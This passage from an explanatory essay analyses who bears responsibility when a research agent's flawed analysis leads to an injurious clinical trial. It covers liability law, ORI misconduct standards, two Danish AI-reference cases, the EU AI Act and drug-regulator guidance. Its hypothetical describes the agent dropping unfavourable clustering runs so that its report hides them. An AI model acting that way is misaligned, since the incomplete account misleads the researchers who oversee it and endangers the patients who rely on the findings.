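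The company also bears much of the responsibility in all three versions. It chose to give people a drug on the basis of a study of ten people, when it could have asked for the sample list and paid another laboratory to repeat the work. Under international standards for clinical trials, a sponsor can delegate tasks but keeps ultimate responsibility for the trial. The journal's referees could also have asked about the batches. The ethics committee and the regulator share some responsibility if the company disclosed in its application how weak the evidence was, and much less if it concealed this.

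A similar case at Duke University did not involve AI agents. Researchers there reported patterns of gene activity that supposedly predicted which chemotherapy would help a patient, and the university used them to choose treatments in clinical trials. Outside statisticians could not reproduce the results. Grens reports in *Oncologist Found Guilty of Misconduct* that in 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research, found that Anil Potti, one of the researchers, had fabricated information in six grant applications and nine papers, all since retracted. Because the finding concerned only Potti, it could not establish what the university should have checked before it treated patients.

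### Who compensates the patients

The two injured participants may care more about compensation than about blame. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, think existing law can handle most harms from research agents. An employer is already liable for its employees' negligence (*respondeat superior*), and a manufacturer can be strictly liable for a defective product, meaning it must pay even if it was careful. They consider it most important to be able to trace which person or agent took each action and why. They also suggest that when agents delegate tasks to one another, their contracts should specify what happens if an experiment fails.

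All of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops research agents and has an interest in how the law treats them. They also leave out research on human participants because they expect human experts to always lead it. But experts led the trial in this example and could still have relied on an agent's error.

The injured patients might get no compensation under either legal principle. An AI agent is not an employee, so under *respondeat superior* the university is liable only if a member of its staff was negligent. If the statistician reviewed the analysis carefully and the batches were balanced, perhaps no one was negligent. The patients could then bring a product liability claim against the agent's maker. The EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product and will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied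 outside a commercial activity, which might exclude some academic agents. It also does not treat information as a product, so the maker could argue that a false paper is only information. The claim would be harder still because the software led to the infection only through a paper and a trial.

Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British asbestos cases. Workers had developed a deadly cancer after exposure at several employers, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each liable employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Courts could similarly divide the cost of a failure among the parties who contributed to the risk.

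Dividing liability can leave patients without full compensation if one party cannot pay. Suppose a patient loses €300,000, and a court assigns 50 per cent to the company, 30 per cent to the agent's maker and 20 per cent to the university. If the company goes bankrupt, the patient receives only €150,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient could recover the whole €300,000 from either the maker or the university, which could then try to recover the others' shares. The British Parliament adopted this rule for the same cancer later in 2006. Joint liability protects patients better, but a university might have to pay for a bankrupt company's mistake.

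Insurance is a simpler solution. EU law requires member states to have a system, such as insurance, for compensating people who are injured in clinical trials. The sponsor usually buys the policy, so this resembles the rule that whoever profits should pay. Patients also do not have to wait for experts to reconstruct what an AI agent did.

### When carelessness becomes misconduct

A researcher can also face a finding of misconduct, which may end a career even if nobody was injured. In the United States, HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024) governs research funded by the NIH and other public health agencies. The revised rule has applied to all institutions since 1 January 2026, according to ORI (2026).

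Research misconduct means fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and does not include honest error. A finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice and proof that misconduct more likely than not occurred. The person must also have acted in one of three states of mind, which ORI's *State of Mind* (2026) explains.

- *Intentionally* means with the aim of carrying out the act.
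- *Knowingly* means with awareness of the act.
- *Recklessly* means with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini have argued since before the revised rule took effect that the third category could cover people who do not check an AI system's output. In *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*, they give the example of someone who writes a paper with ChatGPT without carefully checking it for errors or plagiarism. Their argument has roughly this form:

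1. Researchers know that AI systems sometimes invent material.
2. Publishing the output without checking it shows indifference to that risk.
3. Reporting results with indifference to a known risk of fabrication is reckless.
4. Therefore a researcher who publishes invented material without checking it has acted recklessly.

The third premise follows from the rule, but the first two depend on the case. According to ORI's non-binding guidance, the researcher must have known of the risk "under the particular circumstances", and showing that they should have taken more care is not enough. Evidence that an immunologist knew chatbots invent references might not be enough to show that they knew an agent could invent gene counts. Oddly, this protects the people who know least about their tools, although such ignorance is becoming harder to believe.

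The second premise is strong when a researcher checked nothing. It is weaker for someone who checked the references and the code but missed the discarded clusterings, because incomplete checking can be careless without being indifferent. Resnik and colleagues accept that clearer guidance is needed on the line between reckless and negligent use of agents. They also say it would be unprecedented to charge a scientist with misconduct that an agent performed.

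A reckless researcher commits misconduct only if the result involves fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. The confounded batches involve none of these, so an honest report of that flawed comparison would be an error, not misconduct, however careless it was. The hidden clusterings are closer to misconduct, because falsification includes omitting results in a way that makes the research record inaccurate. If the immunologists knew that their agent often dropped unfavourable runs but never checked for them, an institution might find them reckless. It would have much less reason to do so if they had checked and the software had hidden the runs.

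In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) later applied the argument to invented references, but only when the references function as data, as they do in a review article, and the author did not check them. An invented reference in an ordinary introduction might not qualify.

ORI released guidance on generative AI on 14 August 2026, according to ORI's *Guidance Documents*. The guidance explains how to judge accepted practice and why institutions need evidence beyond the output of AI detectors. ORI does not require institutions to have a policy on generative AI, but says one may help committees decide cases. The guidance applies the existing standard and creates no separate offence of AI misconduct, according to Ankura's *The Research Integrity Challenge Behind ORI’s New AI Guidance*.

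Misconduct law therefore leaves much of the responsibility unassigned. It does not cover honest errors, which include most of the mistakes an agent is likely to make. *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* warns that AI might make unintentional fabrication and falsification more common. The law also covers researchers' conduct, not whether a company sold them defective software. Findings are rare as well. According to Retraction Watch's *U.S. ORI’s first finding of 2026* (2026), ORI made only two in 2025, and its first of 2026 concerned a cancer researcher who had falsified data in two grant applications.

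### Two Danish cases

University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* describes two cases involving AI that Denmark has decided. In one, from February 2025, the Danish Board on Research Misconduct considered a research application that contained fictitious references generated by AI. The board held that the references were fabricated but found no misconduct, because the researchers had not acted intentionally or with gross negligence. They had not written the sections containing the references, and they had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application.

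In May 2025 the board found misconduct in an AI case for the first time. Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, had submitted a manuscript with ten fictitious passages and references in its introduction, including a reference to a work by "John Doe". The journal's editor noticed them, and Bonde withdrew the manuscript. The board considered the number of fictitious items and Bonde's experience as a researcher.

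Bonde disputes the decision and has asked the board to reopen the case. A law professor whom Bonde commissioned argues that background references are not generally "data" under Danish law. Thomas Riis, another law professor at the same university, replies that the word should be read broadly because of the documents behind the law.

The different outcomes fit King's principle fairly well. The researchers in the first case had less control over the false text and had done the review their institution required, while Bonde was responsible for a manuscript that he could have checked. Denmark's gross negligence standard may also cover researchers whom the American standard would not, since it need not require proof that they knew of the risk. But both cases concerned invented references, which anyone can look up, so neither settles how a board would treat a researcher who failed to notice a bad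 clustering.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on companies before anything goes wrong. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it mentions automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the conditions for keeping a decision, except that the article does not mention time.

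These duties will rarely apply to a laboratory. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes employment and law enforcement, but not analyzing laboratory data. The immunologists' agent would therefore probably fall outside the oversight duty even if its maker also sold it for other purposes. If a company later turned the gene list into AI software for diagnosing patients, that software could count as high-risk.

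Most of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A company planning a diagnostic product should confirm which date applies to it.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to tell companies that build on those models about the models' capabilities and limitations. The Act's research exemption does not cover a model sold for general use, so the maker of a research agent should be able to learn about some of the underlying model's weaknesses. This can help laboratories indirectly, but the Act does not require the maker to pass that information on to the researchers who use the agent.

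Chiodo and colleagues criticise the Act for requiring "effective" oversight without specifying what kind of human involvement achieves it. A company might satisfy a careless inspector by appointing someone who can only accept or reject the final output. Chiodo and colleagues want the law to distinguish that arrangement from one in which a person can change the result during the process.

The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research, first published in 2024, cover laboratories and hold researchers accountable for scientific output they produce with AI. They ask research organisations to provide guidance and training and to monitor how staff use the tools, and they advise researchers not to rely substantially on generative AI in sensitive work such as peer review. But the guidelines are not binding, and they do not say how to divide responsibility between a researcher who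 checked carefully and a company whose software concealed a problem.

### Funders and drug regulators

Funders can attach conditions to their grants. NIH (2026) tells researchers who use AI to confirm that information is accurate and to follow the policies of their institutions and journals. It does not plan to raise concerns about AI use that follows responsible practices. According to the University of Maine, an NIH notice has also limited the use of AI in grant applications since September 2025. These rules leave the work of checking AI output to researchers and institutions. A funder could share more of the responsibility by paying for that work, such as by funding a statistician's time.

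Drug regulators become involved when a company wants to test or sell a treatment. In January 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI that produces evidence for the agency's decisions. It describes seven steps for showing that a model is credible for a particular use. How much evidence is required depends on how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it would not apply to the agent that found the immunologists' cell state. It would apply if the company used AI to select trial participants who have cells in that state and relied on the results to show that the drug was safe or effective.

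In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, including early research. They call for a human-centred design, a clearly defined use, documented data, and checks in proportion to the risk. The principles are sensible but not binding, and they do not specify who must check an academic finding before a company builds a trial on it.

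The company and the university can settle that themselves. Their contract could require the university to hand over the sample list, the decision records and every discarded run before the company licenses the finding. It could also require the company to pay an independent laboratory to repeat the study in new patients, with both groups in every batch, before anyone receives the drug.
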